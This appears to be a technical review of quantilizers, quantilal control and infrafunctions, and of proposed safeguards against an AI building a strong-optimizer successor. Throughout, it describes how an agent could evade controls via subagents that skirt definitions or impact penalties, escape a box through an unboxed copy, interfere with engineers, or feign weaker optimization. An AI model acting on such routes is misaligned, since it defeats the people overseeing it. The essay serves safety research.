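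The approximation still has gaps. Suppose each of the five steps appears in 1% of the recordings, no recording contains more than one of them, and all of these recordings rank in the top tenth. Each step then appears in 10% of the recordings the network imitates. A network that ignores what it has already done could combine all five with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Carey's hopping robot also moved each joint by the average of the network's predictions instead of sampling a movement. If half the demonstrators had pushed a joint forward and half backward, the robot would have kept it still, which no demonstrator did. The cost bound doesn't cover actions that γ never produces.

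### Costs that add up over time

The factor of (1/q)ⁿ allows for harms that depend in any way on the complete sequence of actions. Separate draws would be much safer if the total harm were the sum of harms that each depended on a single action. An agent that draws from the top tenth 100 times takes each action at most ten times as often as one that draws from γ, so its total expected harm is at most ten times as large. Its average U is still 0.95, and the guarantee is no weaker. Taylor considered this case for a series of independent games.

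Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended it in 2018 to situations where each action affects what the agent can do next, and called the result *quantilal control*. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty, and both add up over time. A reference policy, σ, plays the role of γ. The designers assume only that the total expected penalty under σ is at most 1.

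The agent chooses the policy that does best if the penalties fall in the worst possible places. Kosoy proves that this is the same as maximizing

average reward − η × (largest ratio),

where the ratio compares the share of time the agent spends in a state with the share σ spends there, and η sets how heavily penalties count. (Later periods can have less weight in these shares.) The largest ratio does the work of 1/q. If the agent spends ten times as long in some state as σ does, the worst-case penalty is ten times as large.

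Suppose the agent makes a long series of unrelated choices with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it always draws from the top fraction q, it gets 1 − q/2 − η/q. With η = 0.005, the best q is 0.1, which gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which U overstates the true utility under σ. The result is then a lower bound on the agent's expected true utility. In this example, if U overstates true utility by 0.005 on average, the agent can expect an average true utility of at least 0.90.

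Now suppose there is also a state in which a strong optimizer is running, and σ spends 10⁻¹⁰ of its time there. The agent has already accepted a ratio of 10, so it can spend up to 10⁻⁹ of its time there without increasing the deduction. Spending 10⁻⁸ would require a ratio of 100, which would raise the deduction from 0.05 to 0.5. If the optimizer yields 1 per period instead of 0.95, the agent would gain less than 10⁻⁹ in return. The deduction is the same whether building the optimizer takes one step or five, because the limit applies to time spent in the state. Quantilal control can therefore do the useful work that separate draws allow while keeping the stricter limit of a single draw.

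If the states describe only the current trade, the penalty can't depend on whether the agent has completed the fifth step of a plan, so the guarantee doesn't cover that step. Designers would need states that record whether a strong optimizer exists and how far the agent has progressed toward building one, which is hard when the boundary of M is so unclear. Kosoy's method finds the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but a realistic list of states would be enormous.

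The limit also restricts good outcomes. *Mild optimization* raises the concern that a quantilizer will choose policies that fall short of good long-run outcomes if those outcomes are very improbable given the status quo. In quantilal control, if σ spends one millionth of its time in a world without some disease, an agent with a ratio of 10 can spend at most one hundred-thousandth of its time there. To spend half its time there, the agent would need a ratio of 500,000, and the deduction would be 2,500.

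Replanning creates another problem that bears directly on self-replacement. Kosoy notes that an ordinary optimal policy doesn't depend on where the agent starts, but a quantilal policy does, because the worst-case penalties depend on the starting point. An agent that replans after taking four of the five steps will treat its current position as the start. From there, σ takes the last step with probability 0.01, so a ratio of 10 allows the agent a probability of 0.1. If it had replanned after every step, its probability of taking all five could have reached 10⁻⁵, as if it had never used quantilal control. Like the game-show contestant who judged each offer as it arose, the agent does worse by reconsidering, so its earlier self would have had reason to stop it.

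The agent can avoid this by following its original policy. Kosoy shows that the policy can be simple to follow, since it needs to depend only on the current state and the time, and often only on the state. But her method assumes the agent knows in advance how its actions change the state, and she left for later work the case where it has to learn this. She hoped that quantilization could also help agents avoid *traps*, provided the reference policy seldom falls into one. A trap is a mistake that an agent can't undo, such as building a successor that no one can switch off. As Carey notes, Everitt and colleagues had analyzed quantilization in multi-step problems in 2017, but those problems were *ergodic*, which roughly means that no mistake is permanent.

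### The quantilizer under each meaning of stability

A quantilizer that chooses step by step is reflectively consistent as long as γ gives becoming or building a maximizer a total probability below q. It then still has some chance of carrying on as it is and some chance of building another quantilizer like itself. If the total reaches q, the maximizer actions fill the whole top group that it chooses from. Designers can therefore make a consistent quantilizer inconsistent by lowering q, without changing its goal or γ.

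*Mild optimization* attributes the stronger property of reflective stability to quantilizers, but a quantilizer has it only when γ makes replacement improbable. The design itself contributes no stability. In the example with a 1% chance of replacement, the agent is 99 times as likely to carry on as to replace itself. Under γ, however, carrying on is 999 times as likely, so quantilizing has weakened the agent's resistance to replacement. When γ gives two successors equal probability, the agent is at least as likely to build the maximizer as the other one.

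To apply Gillen's definition, suppose that an agent may follow a plan that avoids its safeguard at most once in 1,000 tasks, and that each task has 100 decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws a whole policy meets this standard if γ(M) is at most 1 in 10,000. One that ranks its options again at each decision is sure to meet it if, at every decision, γ gives a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000,000 to actions that complete a strong optimizer, which also adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over 100 decisions. But the whole-policy agent needs its bound to hold only on average over everything γ might do, whereas the step-by-step agent needs its bound to hold after every history it can reach, including those in which it has already rented the computers and written the training program.

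## Worst-case goals that give the agent a reason to stay mild

A quantilizer that chooses step by step gives its top score to replacing itself with a maximizer, and only the rarity of that action under γ makes it unlikely to do so. It would have a reason to stay mild if its goal scored a maximizing successor below a mild one. Researchers found such a goal by asking what an agent would have to believe about its utility function for quantilizing to be its best response.

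### Taylor's two readings of a quantilizer

Taylor supplied most of the answer in two posts. *Quantilization*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, dates them to September 2015 and January 2016. In the earlier post, she proves that a q-quantilizer has the highest expected U of all distributions that satisfy the cost bound. A distribution that gives any action a probability above γ(a)/q violates that bound for at least one possible cost function.

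In the earlier example of ten equally likely trading plans with q = 0.2, suppose an agent takes plan 10 with probability 0.6. If plan 10 has a cost of 10 and the other plans have none, the expected cost is 1 under γ and 6 for the agent, which is above the bound of 5.

A quantilizer thus maximizes expected U over distributions, subject to a constraint. The theorem gives no reason for an agent to care about the constraint, but Taylor suggests one in a later post. In that post, U is an estimate of the true utility V, and it overstates V by a hidden cost that averages at most ε under γ. The agent chooses a distribution, and then an adversary who knows the choice assigns the hidden costs to actions. The rarer an action is under γ, the larger the cost the adversary can assign to it. With ε = 1, the adversary can assign a cost of 10 to an action with a one in ten chance under γ, or a cost of a million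 to an action with a one in a million chance. The agent does best against this adversary by quantilizing.

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, for a utility of zero, and it acts only if it can guarantee more than that. In the trading example, the crash plan's hidden damage averages 100 under γ, so ε must be at least 100. Sampling γ itself then gives the best available guarantee, 8.5 − 100 = −91.5, so the agent does nothing. If γ gave the crash plan a probability of one in a million and divided the rest equally among the other nine plans, ε could be as low as 0.001. The agent would then take plan 9 almost every time, with a guarantee of about 8.99.

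### Goals made of many utility functions

An ordinary utility function can't produce this caution. *Infrafunctions Proofs*, a companion to *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, proves that a mixture of actions is optimal only if every action in it is optimal. Otherwise the agent could raise its expected utility by moving probability from a worse action to a better one, as when a 0.2-quantilizer stops drawing plan 9 and always takes plan 10. Assigning probabilities to several utility functions doesn't help, because the agent can average them into one and maximize the average.

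An *infrafunction* is a goal that judges each option by its worst score across a set of utility functions. An option can be a single action or a probability distribution over actions. Suppose that action A is worth 10 under one utility function and 0 under another, while action B is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Either action alone has a worst score of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5 under both functions, so its worst score is 5, and an agent with this goal strictly prefers to randomize.

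A scoring rule for distributions is *concave* if a mixture of two distributions never scores below the corresponding average of their scores. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proves that any concave rule that also meets a mild continuity condition is equivalent to taking the worst case over some set of utility functions. The agent still maximizes, but its score can be highest at a mixture.

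### The price of a large ratio

For quantilization, the set contains every utility function V that differs from U by at most ε on average under γ. Write μ(a) for the agent's probability of taking action a, e(a) for the error U(a) − V(a), and R for the largest value of μ(a)/γ(a). The amount by which the agent overestimates its expected utility is

Σ μ(a)e(a) = Σ γ(a) × [μ(a)/γ(a)] × e(a) ≤ R × Σ γ(a)|e(a)| ≤ εR.

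The adversary can reach this limit by putting the entire error on the action with the largest ratio. The worst-case value of a distribution is therefore

expected U − ε × R.

By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, the q-quantilizer's distribution is the best of those whose largest ratio is 1/q, so the agent only has to choose q. Kosoy's formula for quantilal control has the same form, but her ratio compares time spent in states.

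Suppose that U is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under γ. A q-quantilizer has an expected U of 1 − q/2, so its worst-case value is

1 − q/2 − ε/q.

The two deductions have a fixed product, ε/2, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at q = √(2ε), where the value is 1 − √(2ε):

| Average error the agent allows for (ε) | Best q | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
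| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The agent stays mild only while it doubts that U is exact. If it cuts ε by a factor of 100, it cuts q by a factor of 10, and if it became certain, it would maximize U. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* accordingly describes an agent that thinks its utility function is "unfixably corrupted" and has no other beliefs about what the true one is.

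The ε here limits the absolute size of the error, which is a stronger assumption than Carey's. He limits only the average hidden effect, so benefits can cancel harms. In the earlier example, where 98% of policies have a hidden benefit of 10 and 2% have a hidden harm of 490, the average effect is zero, but the average size is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 490 = 19.6. The designer would therefore have to set ε to at least 19.6, which would make the agent cautious enough to account for the harm. Hidden benefits no longer break the guarantee, but they make ε larger and the agent more cautious.

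How mild the agent is depends on what it assumes about the errors. If it assumes a root-mean-square error of at most ε, it weights each action above a cutoff by how far its score exceeds the cutoff. With ε = 0.005 and evenly spread scores, it draws only from the top 4.2%, and the best actions get about 47 times their original probability, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer. If it assumes that U is off by at most ε for every action γ allows, rare actions carry no extra risk, so it simply maximizes.

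A penalty on KL divergence also gives a concave score, so it can make an agent prefer to randomize, but it protects against a much narrower range of errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough (a heavy tail), some policies under such a penalty earn arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the base model. If γ gives an action a probability of one in a billion and the agent raises it to 1%, the divergence is only about 0.15 nats, because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio and weights it by that 1%. The largest ratio is ten million, which gives a penalty of 50,000 at ε = 0.005. The same paper measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so the weakness may not matter for those models. Still, an agent can have a stable preference for randomizing and randomize in an unsafe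 way.

### How the goal scores a successor

Now let the agent hand its next decision to a successor. There are a million options, equally likely under γ, with U again spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.005, the possible successors score as follows:

| Successor | Expected U | Largest ratio | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from γ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0.75 | 2 | 0.74 |
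| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.995 | 100 | 0.495 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000,000 | −4,999 |

An agent that ranks successors by expected U puts the maximizer first. With the worst-case goal, the maximizer comes last, because it always takes the same action and the adversary can put the entire error on that action. One commenter on the post described this as a utility function in the set that spikes downward at the chosen action. If a successor spreads its choice over 100,000 actions, any one spike has little effect.

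Even a small chance of building the maximizer lowers the worst-case value. If the agent builds it with probability p and otherwise builds a 0.1-quantilizer, it gains 0.05p in expected U and loses about 5,000p through the larger ratio. At p = 1 in 1,000, the worst-case value falls from 0.90 to −4.1. The agent therefore strictly prefers not to build the maximizer, and it would also accept some loss to prevent other people from turning it into one. The table also shows that the agent prefers mildness only up to a point. It would decline to become a 0.5-quantilizer, but if someone had built it as a 0.01-quantilizer, it would want to become a 0.1-quantilizer.

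An algorithm that merely samples the top fraction has none of these preferences. It makes the same choice as the worst-case agent among ordinary actions, and the two differ only when one of the options is a successor. Only the worst-case agent applies the reasoning that led it to randomize to the successor as well. Gillen makes this point in favor of infrafunctions, arguing that an agent that randomizes because of the worst-case calculation will create other agents that randomize in the same way.

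This works only if the goal applies to the successor's choices in the same way as to the agent's own. Suppose instead that the ratio covers only the agent's own actions, and that γ gives "write and run a maximizer" a probability of 0.001. The agent can then take that action 1% of the time with a ratio of 10, which it already accepts for its other actions. The million-to-one concentration happens inside the successor, which the ratio doesn't cover, so the agent's odds are again those of an ordinary quantilizer. Gillen allows for an alternative goal that depends on the resulting state of the world, regardless of who acts, and is more pessimistic when that state is unfamiliar.

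The successor's choices can also be common under γ. Suppose that people start a maximizer 2% of the time, that these maximizers all take the same best action, and that the agent counts this action as its own. The action's probability under γ is then at least 0.02, so the agent can take it 20% of the time at a ratio of 10, and with ε = 0.005 it will do so. This 20% is the familiar limit γ(M)/q. The worst-case goal removes the extra incentive to concentrate, but it doesn't make the agent avoid things γ does often. Under the agent's assumption, the average error across that 2% is at most 0.005/0.02 = 0.25, so it has no reason to avoid the action.

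A reader in the discussion with Gillen asked whether quantilizing separately at each step, scoring each action by the utility expected to follow it, would match an infrafunction over the whole episode. The reader found the question difficult and left it open. The five-step plan to build an optimizer shows that the two can differ. Separate draws with q = 0.1 can raise that plan's probability by a factor of 100,000, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵. At ε = 0.005 the infrafunction would deduct 500 for this increase, so an agent with that goal would not follow the step-by-step procedure.

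### Keeping the goal after the coin has landed

An agent that randomizes may have no reason to act on the result. In the example with actions A and B, suppose the agent tosses a coin and gets heads, which means A. A alone has a worst score of 0, while tossing again has an expected score of 5 even in the worst case. If the agent judged its options afresh after each toss, it would toss forever or rewrite itself to stop tossing.

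*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* avoids this by changing the goal in a predictable way as the agent learns what has happened. Each utility function keeps credit for what the agent would have done in the other branches, weighted by their probability. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have taken B, which is worth 0 under the first function and 10 under the second. That branch had a probability of one half, so the functions carry credits of 0 and 5:

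| Choice after heads | First function | Second function | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | ½ × 10 + 0 = 5 | ½ × 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Take B | ½ × 0 + 0 = 0 | ½ × 10 + 5 = 10 | 0 |
| Toss again | ½ × 5 + 0 = 2.5 | ½ × 5 + 5 = 7.5 | 2.5 |

The agent now prefers to follow the coin toss. Each score is the value of the whole plan across both outcomes, so the best choice after heads is also the best way to complete the original plan.

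The post's theorem of *dynamic consistency* generalizes this. If an agent knows its environment and has fixed what it would do in every other branch, then pursuing the updated infrafunction from any point onward does at least as well, as judged by its original infrafunction, as pursuing any other goal, including an ordinary utility function. The agent therefore never has a positive reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer of some other goal, though it may be indifferent to doing so, because ties are possible. The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues have much the same limitation.

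The post acknowledges a drawback of the update. What the agent should do now depends on what it would have done in situations that never arose. If a utility function did well in those situations, the agent now gives it almost no weight and will accept a worse outcome by that function to get a better one by functions that did badly. The agent therefore has to remember or reconstruct its whole plan. A quantilal agent that replans from its current position lacks this memory, so it can end up exceeding its original limits.

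Economists know a version of this problem from the Ellsberg urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. A worst-case chooser offered $10 million for guessing the color of a drawn ball would rather bet on red than on green, since there may be no green balls. If a blue ball also wins the prize whichever color is chosen, the chooser prefers green, because green and blue together make up two thirds of the balls. Suppose the chooser then learns, before betting, that the ball isn't blue. Both problems are now the same choice between red and green, but sticking to the original plans means choosing red in the first and green in the second. The chooser can do this only by taking account of what a blue ball would have paid.

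Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, disputes many theorists' conclusion that agents who depart from expected utility can't be dynamically consistent. He argues that standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict. Hill's agents face unknown probabilities, whereas the infrafunction agent is unsure of its utility function, but both cases bear on whether a cautious agent must see its caution as a defect to fix.

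One reader of the post disliked making randomness essential to how the agent evaluates options, worried that planning for the worst case brings maximization back in, and wondered whether considering the worst 10% of possible utility functions would be enough. It could be, in the sense that scoring each distribution by its average over the worst tenth is still concave, so it can still reward randomizing. The post shows that a geometric average of non-negative utility functions is also an infrafunction. For A and B, it gives each action alone a score of √(10 × 0) = 0 and the coin toss √(5 × 5) = 5. A preference for randomizing therefore doesn't require complete pessimism, but the ε guarantee does because it has to hold wherever the errors are.

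### Gillen's objections

Gillen likes infrafunctions as a description of a mild agent's goals but thinks the post gives the wrong reasons for their stability. His first complaint is that assuming an average error of at most ε hides most of the difficulty. The same complaint underlies his argument from a single choice.

The worst-case agent prefers to stay mild whether or not the assumption is true, but its safety depends on the assumption. Suppose the designers set ε to 0.005, while one policy in 10,000 under γ builds an optimizer with a gap of 1,000 between U and V. These policies alone raise the average error to 0.1. The agent still quantilizes with q = 0.1, although its expected loss can be as high as 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is more than it gains. With the correct ε, it would have chosen q = 0.45 and guaranteed itself a utility of 0.55.

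A reader replied that the post only showed that quantilizers fit within the framework, and that any quantilizer therefore acts as if it believed the bound. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it gives an existing quantilizer no new reason to stay mild. The agent gains such a reason only if it evaluates its successors with the worst-case formula and its designers supply a value of ε they can defend.

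Gillen also objects that dynamic consistency is the wrong property. The theorem shows that an agent has an incentive to keep the same infrafunction whatever it observes, and he doesn't see why stability requires this. He asked whether a causal decision theorist couldn't also be reflectively stable. The reader pointed out that such an agent would rewrite itself before facing Newcomb's problem. Gillen agreed, and said he had meant stability in his narrower sense, which concerns plans that avoid the agent's safeguard.

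An agent can keep its goal without keeping its safeguard, and the reverse is also possible. An agent whose infrafunction covers only its own actions can keep that goal forever and still write a maximizer 1% of the time. An assistant that takes a new goal from its user every morning keeps its safeguard if it always quantilizes and delegates only to other quantilizers. The theorem still helps answer the objection that a randomizing agent must want to stop randomizing. It doesn't settle Gillen's question about plans that go around the safeguard, because the answer depends on what the infrafunction covers.

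To account for what a successor does, the goal has to cover histories, meaning everything that happens, and not just the agent's policy. This creates a further problem, because histories also include what people do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that engineers will build a new kind of power station, that this would lead to a world unlike anything under γ, and that the worst utility function in the set gives such a world −100. The agent expects to lose 10 this way and can avoid the loss by stopping the engineers. A goal that covers only policies gives it no reason to stop them, because their plans don't make the agent's own behavior any more unusual.

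Gillen doesn't think designers can avoid this disadvantage. The goal has to cover the actions of optimizers that the agent creates, and a rule that covers those extends easily to all consequences. The only restraint he mentions is that stopping people may be unusual enough to score badly. That would deter the agent from locking up the engineers, but probably not from writing a discouraging report about their project, because people often write such reports.

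### Simple boundaries

Gillen doubts that a simple γ can single out the policies that create optimizers, so he proposes drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar behavior and states of the world. When a plan crosses a boundary, the goal allows for worse possible outcomes, which Gillen describes as giving more power to "Murphy", the adversary of Murphy's law.

Suppose a trading agent crosses one boundary if it uses more computing power than past projects did, and another if it runs programs without human review. Each crossing lowers its worst-case score by 50. Trading directly scores 0.9. Building an unsupervised optimizer on rented computers would score 1, but it crosses both boundaries, so its score falls to −99. The agent can calculate this when it considers the plan, without first ranking every policy it might have followed. An infrafunction defined only over policies wouldn't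 avoid that work, because the designers would already have had to work out the consequences of most policies to establish ε.

The boundaries have to be simple enough for the agent to learn from relatively few examples, nearly all showing ordinary behavior, or perhaps from an abstract description. Gillen expects simple and conservative boundaries to hold up better against a search for loopholes. The boundaries also let designers permit strong optimization in some areas while restricting it in others, which a single q can't do.

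He offers this as his best guess at a workaround, and neither he nor the readers who replied tested it. A boundary protects only against plans that cross it, so if a strong optimizer can run on an ordinary laptop while a reviewer watches without understanding it, the trading agent incurs no penalty for building one. Designers could tighten the boundary to exclude that program, but this would also exclude much of the software that traders normally write. Every boundary around states of the world also gives the agent another reason to keep people from crossing it.

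## Safeguards against building a strong optimizer

Worst-case goals and conservative boundaries lower the score the agent gives to a strong optimizer. Designers can also lower γ(M)/q by removing strong optimizers from γ or by keeping q large enough that selection has little effect. Other proposals try to limit what a successor can do once it exists. Most of them depend on recognizing a strong optimizer.

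### Filtering the base distribution

The most direct safeguard is to delete M from γ. Suppose that γ(M) = 0.02 and that the policies in M rank highest, so a 0.01-quantilizer is certain to build a strong optimizer. The designers add a filter that rejects 99% of M and nothing else. Under the old γ, the remaining 1% of M had probability 0.0002, and everything that passes the filter had total probability 0.9802. M therefore has probability 0.0002/0.9802 ≈ 0.000204 under the new γ, and the agent builds a strong optimizer with probability at most 0.000204/0.01, or about 2%.

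The filter lowers γ(M) but leaves the incentive as it was. The missed policies still rank at the top, so the danger returns as q falls:

| q | Chance of a strong optimizer without the filter | Highest chance with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.0002 | 100% | 100% |

To bring the chance down to 1 in 10,000 at q = 0.01, the filter could miss only about one in 20,000 members of M. Rejecting harmless policies raises the chance, because the members of M that the filter missed then make up a larger share of what remains. If the filter also rejected half of the harmless policies, the 2% would become 4%.

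The agent also has to apply the filter before ranking. Suppose it instead draws from the top 1% of the original γ and draws again whenever the filter rejects the result. That top 1% consists entirely of M, so the redrawing ends only when the filter wrongly accepts a member of M, and the agent always builds a strong optimizer.

The 2% is an upper limit whichever members of M the filter misses, but the filter may reduce the risk much less than its miss rate suggests. Suppose only one in a hundred members of M works well enough to rank in the top 1%, and the others are failed projects that score badly. Without a filter, the agent builds a strong optimizer 2% of the time. A filter that catches every failed project and misses every working one has a miss rate of 1%, and the agent still builds a strong optimizer 2% of the time. This happens because the agent chooses from the top-scoring options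 that pass the filter, and those include the working projects it missed. Designers would have trouble detecting this pattern, since they can measure the miss rate only on strong optimizers they recognized by some other means.

In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong argues that an imperfect definition of a successor is simply an excuse to create one that skirts the definition. His example is a rule that the AI's influence must end if the AI is destroyed, which gives the AI a reason to build powerful successors that would carefully undo their own work if that happened. A maximizer would look for such a plan and carry it out. A quantilizer with a γ based on human behavior can choose it at most 1/q times as often as people do, and hardly anyone would choose it. So as long as the quantilizer's own search for good policies doesn't produce optimizers designed to evade its filter, the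 filter mainly has to catch the ones people ordinarily build, which are easier to catch.

### What the filter has to recognize

A filter can't reject everything that steers its surroundings, because even a thermostat does that. Armstrong describes harder cases in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), where a "subagent" is anything an agent creates to carry out its task. A subagent might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

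The best definition he had found relies on how planning intelligences react to events. A meteor heading toward Earth should have a large influence on the future, but a capable subagent will divert it. A large event that has little effect is therefore a sign that such a subagent is present. However, an agent that knew about this test could program its subagents not to react in the way the test detects.

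In a later post, Armstrong tries to grade subagents by how much information they process. In his example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others. Clippy is about to be put to sleep, so it programs a robot to open a door. A few seconds later, a voice will announce where the paperclip is. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement always succeeds, so their success rates show which robot processes more information.

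Armstrong then adds a guard who tries to stop the robot. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a cannon has to aim and an unarmed one has to talk its way past. The robot with the bomb processes the least information, so a filter that used this scale would rate the deadliest robot as the mildest. Armstrong expected the approach to fail "without something more".

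Designers can avoid having to define M by restricting the agent's outputs, one of the methods Armstrong lists. If a trading agent can only buy or sell from a fixed list of shares, it can't write a program, so γ(M) is practically zero however they define M. This works for narrow tasks but offers much less protection if the output is text that people act on, because the text can explain how to build an optimizer. Armstrong's example is an AI that stays in its box and answers questions while plotting to create an unboxed copy of itself.

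### Counting a successor's optimization

In *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky proposes counting a successor's optimization toward the agent's own total. This requires a unit, which he doesn't supply. One possible unit is the bit, as used in Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), which links q to optimization power, measured as the number of times an agent can halve the set of options. A 0.01-quantilizer uses log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits.

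Suppose designers give an agent a total allowance of 6.6 bits. It could use 3.3 of them by quantilizing with q = 0.1 and leave 3.3 for a successor, which could also be a 0.1-quantilizer. A maximizer choosing among a million equally likely options would use 19.9 bits, so the agent would have to reject it as a successor. Together, the two mild agents can make a plan at most 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely as it is under γ, the same limit as for a single draw with q = 0.01. Bits add when probability ratios multiply, so a fixed allowance would keep this limit from growing by a factor of 1/q with each draw, which is what makes step-by-step quantilizing dangerous. If the successor built another agent, it would have to pass on what was left of the allowance.

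The designers would first have to choose what to measure against, as the thermostat example shows. Suppose an unheated room is within the desired range one hour in four, independently of the other hours. Measured against the unheated room, keeping it in that range for a whole day takes 24 × 2 = 48 bits, far more than the agent's allowance. The designers could instead measure against γ, which includes people's usual ways of heating rooms. If half the policies in γ involve a working thermostat, a comfortable day has a probability of at least one half and uses at most 1 bit.

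But this also gives familiar strong optimizers a low bit count. A maximizer that people start 2% of the time, always with the same outcome, counts for at most log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 bits, which is within the allowance. Measuring against γ avoids ruling out thermostats, as measuring against an empty room would, but it permits whatever γ does often, so the designers would still have to lower γ(M) by other means.

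The agent also has to predict how strongly a successor will optimize, including through anything the successor later builds. This is easy if the successor is a copy of the agent but hard if it is a program that learns. The safeguard also needs a rule for deciding which optimization to attribute to the agent. For example, an engineer whom the agent hires searches for good solutions, but did so before the agent was involved.

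### Choosing q from the proxy's reliability

The danger in the filter's table comes from small values of q. Gillen proposes letting the quality of U determine how small q can be. The designers first train U, a model of human utility, on examples of people doing tasks. They then compute a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on the model's average error in ordinary situations, and choose the distribution over policies with the best worst-case utility given that bound. If the bound is on the average distance between U and the true utility, this distribution is always a quantilizer, as Taylor had shown. Gillen bounds a different measure of error, and the best distribution sometimes also excludes policies at the very top whose scores are too uncertain.

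The simplest way to get a bound is to keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those. Suppose that errors lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.001 on the held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives an upper limit on the true average at 95% confidence. If U is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under γ, the best choice is q = √(2ε), where ε is that limit:

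| Held-out examples | Limit on average error (ε) | Best q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

When designers have no examples to spare, they can use a bound derived from theory, but such bounds tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a program for reading handwritten digits to about 16%, although the actual error is around 1.8%. If the same figures applied to a utility model, the designers would set q to 0.57 when 0.19 would be enough, and the guaranteed utility would fall from 0.81 to 0.43.

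This method helps by stopping designers from selecting harder than they can justify, though it doesn't change γ(M) or the incentive to build a maximizer. With γ(M) = 0.02, a quantilizer with q = 0.16 builds a strong optimizer at most 12.5% of the time, while one with q = 0.01 could build one every time. Gillen expects the method to limit capabilities strongly until researchers get much better at teaching values to machines. One of his readers worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more. Gillen thought the temptation might be slightly weaker when q is calculated than when someone picks it by hand.

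The calculation is also least reliable for strong optimizers, because it assumes that no error exceeds 1. Even if none of the 10,000 held-out examples contains a strong optimizer, γ(M) could still be 0.0003 at the same level of confidence. If U differed from true utility by 1,000 for each of these policies, the right q would rise from 0.16 to about 0.77. Gillen notes that the bound gives little useful information about situations that never occur in the training distribution. He also warns that a language model trained to approximate this kind of agent might learn to pretend that it optimizes less than it does.

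### Penalizing influence

Gillen concedes that an agent with a well-chosen q might still build a maximizer. In 2023, his best guess at a remedy was to penalize policies that gain much more power than a quantilizer should have. He would measure power with Alex Turner's *attainable utility*, which is how well an agent could achieve various goals if it tried.

A quantilizer needs only a small penalty of this kind. Suppose the harmless policies have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the policies in M score 1. With q = 0.01, deducting 0.02 from the scores of the policies in M puts them below the cutoff, so the quantilizer never selects them. A maximizer would still build a strong optimizer if the benefit exceeded the penalty, but in this example the benefit over the top-ranked harmless policies is tiny. The penalty therefore removes the incentive for every policy whose gain in power it detects.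 Policies whose gain it doesn't detect stay at the top, as do harmful policies that a filter misses.

A penalty on an agent's measured power may miss many ways of building a strong optimizer. Armstrong concluded in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that subagents mainly neutralize attempts to control an agent by limiting its attainable utility. A quantilizer wouldn't set out to exploit this weakness, but the penalty would still do nothing if the ordinary ways of building a strong optimizer leave the builder's own measured power unchanged.

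This is an instance of a general problem described in Armstrong's 2015 post, which is that a limit on an agent doesn't bind what the agent creates. If designers allow an AI only a fixed number of computer cycles to achieve X, it can use them to build a subagent that wants X and has no such limit. Limits on energy fail in the same way. An off switch may also do little if the AI's subagents are already at work. Even an AI that is motivated to shut itself down when it finishes has no reason to shut down its subagents too.

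Armstrong thinks that penalties on influence do better than these limits because they apply to effects. If a subagent transformed the world, that change would count as part of the first agent's influence. These methods don't forbid subagents or require their destruction, but they should keep subagents from having much effect. He doubts that this is robust, because any remaining subagents can exploit a loophole in the definition of influence.

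He thinks the most promising approach is to make the AI ensure that nobody could later detect it had existed, which would give it a reason to erase its subagents along with every other trace. But an AI that has painted a car has to leave the paint, so the designers would have to exempt the result they want. The more complicated that result is, the more the exemption could hide. If the result is a new factory, for example, its control system could contain a strong optimizer.

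He also raises the possibility of building agents that keep their subagents aligned with their own goals. If the first agent had a well-defined goal of dying, its subagents would share it and die too. In 2016 he wrote that nobody yet had such a definition.

### Judging how answers are reached

People can also examine how a system arrives at its answers. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, by Abram Demski, describes a process that quantilizes over whole question-answering systems. Each system can answer ordinary questions and propose both a safe distribution of other systems and a way to score them.

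People supply the first safe distribution and the first scoring rule, and a quantilizer uses them to select systems. The process then samples two of these systems. One supplies the next safe distribution and the other the next scoring rule, so no system scores itself. These steps repeat until another round changes nothing.

Demski's earlier version judged the starting distributions only by their later consequences, which he says left it wide open to optimizers arising inside the systems. In the new version, people also inspect the systems' source code and the steps they take, and label what looks wrong. A system that got good answers by running an unrestrained search could therefore still score badly. People can also mark down systems that fail to penalize such searches in others. Because each round's systems shape the next round's, the labels also affect later generations. If the labels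 work, they lower the probability of M in each new safe distribution and remove the reward for building strong optimizers. They can work only if people, or the systems trained on their judgments, can recognize a strong optimizer from its code.
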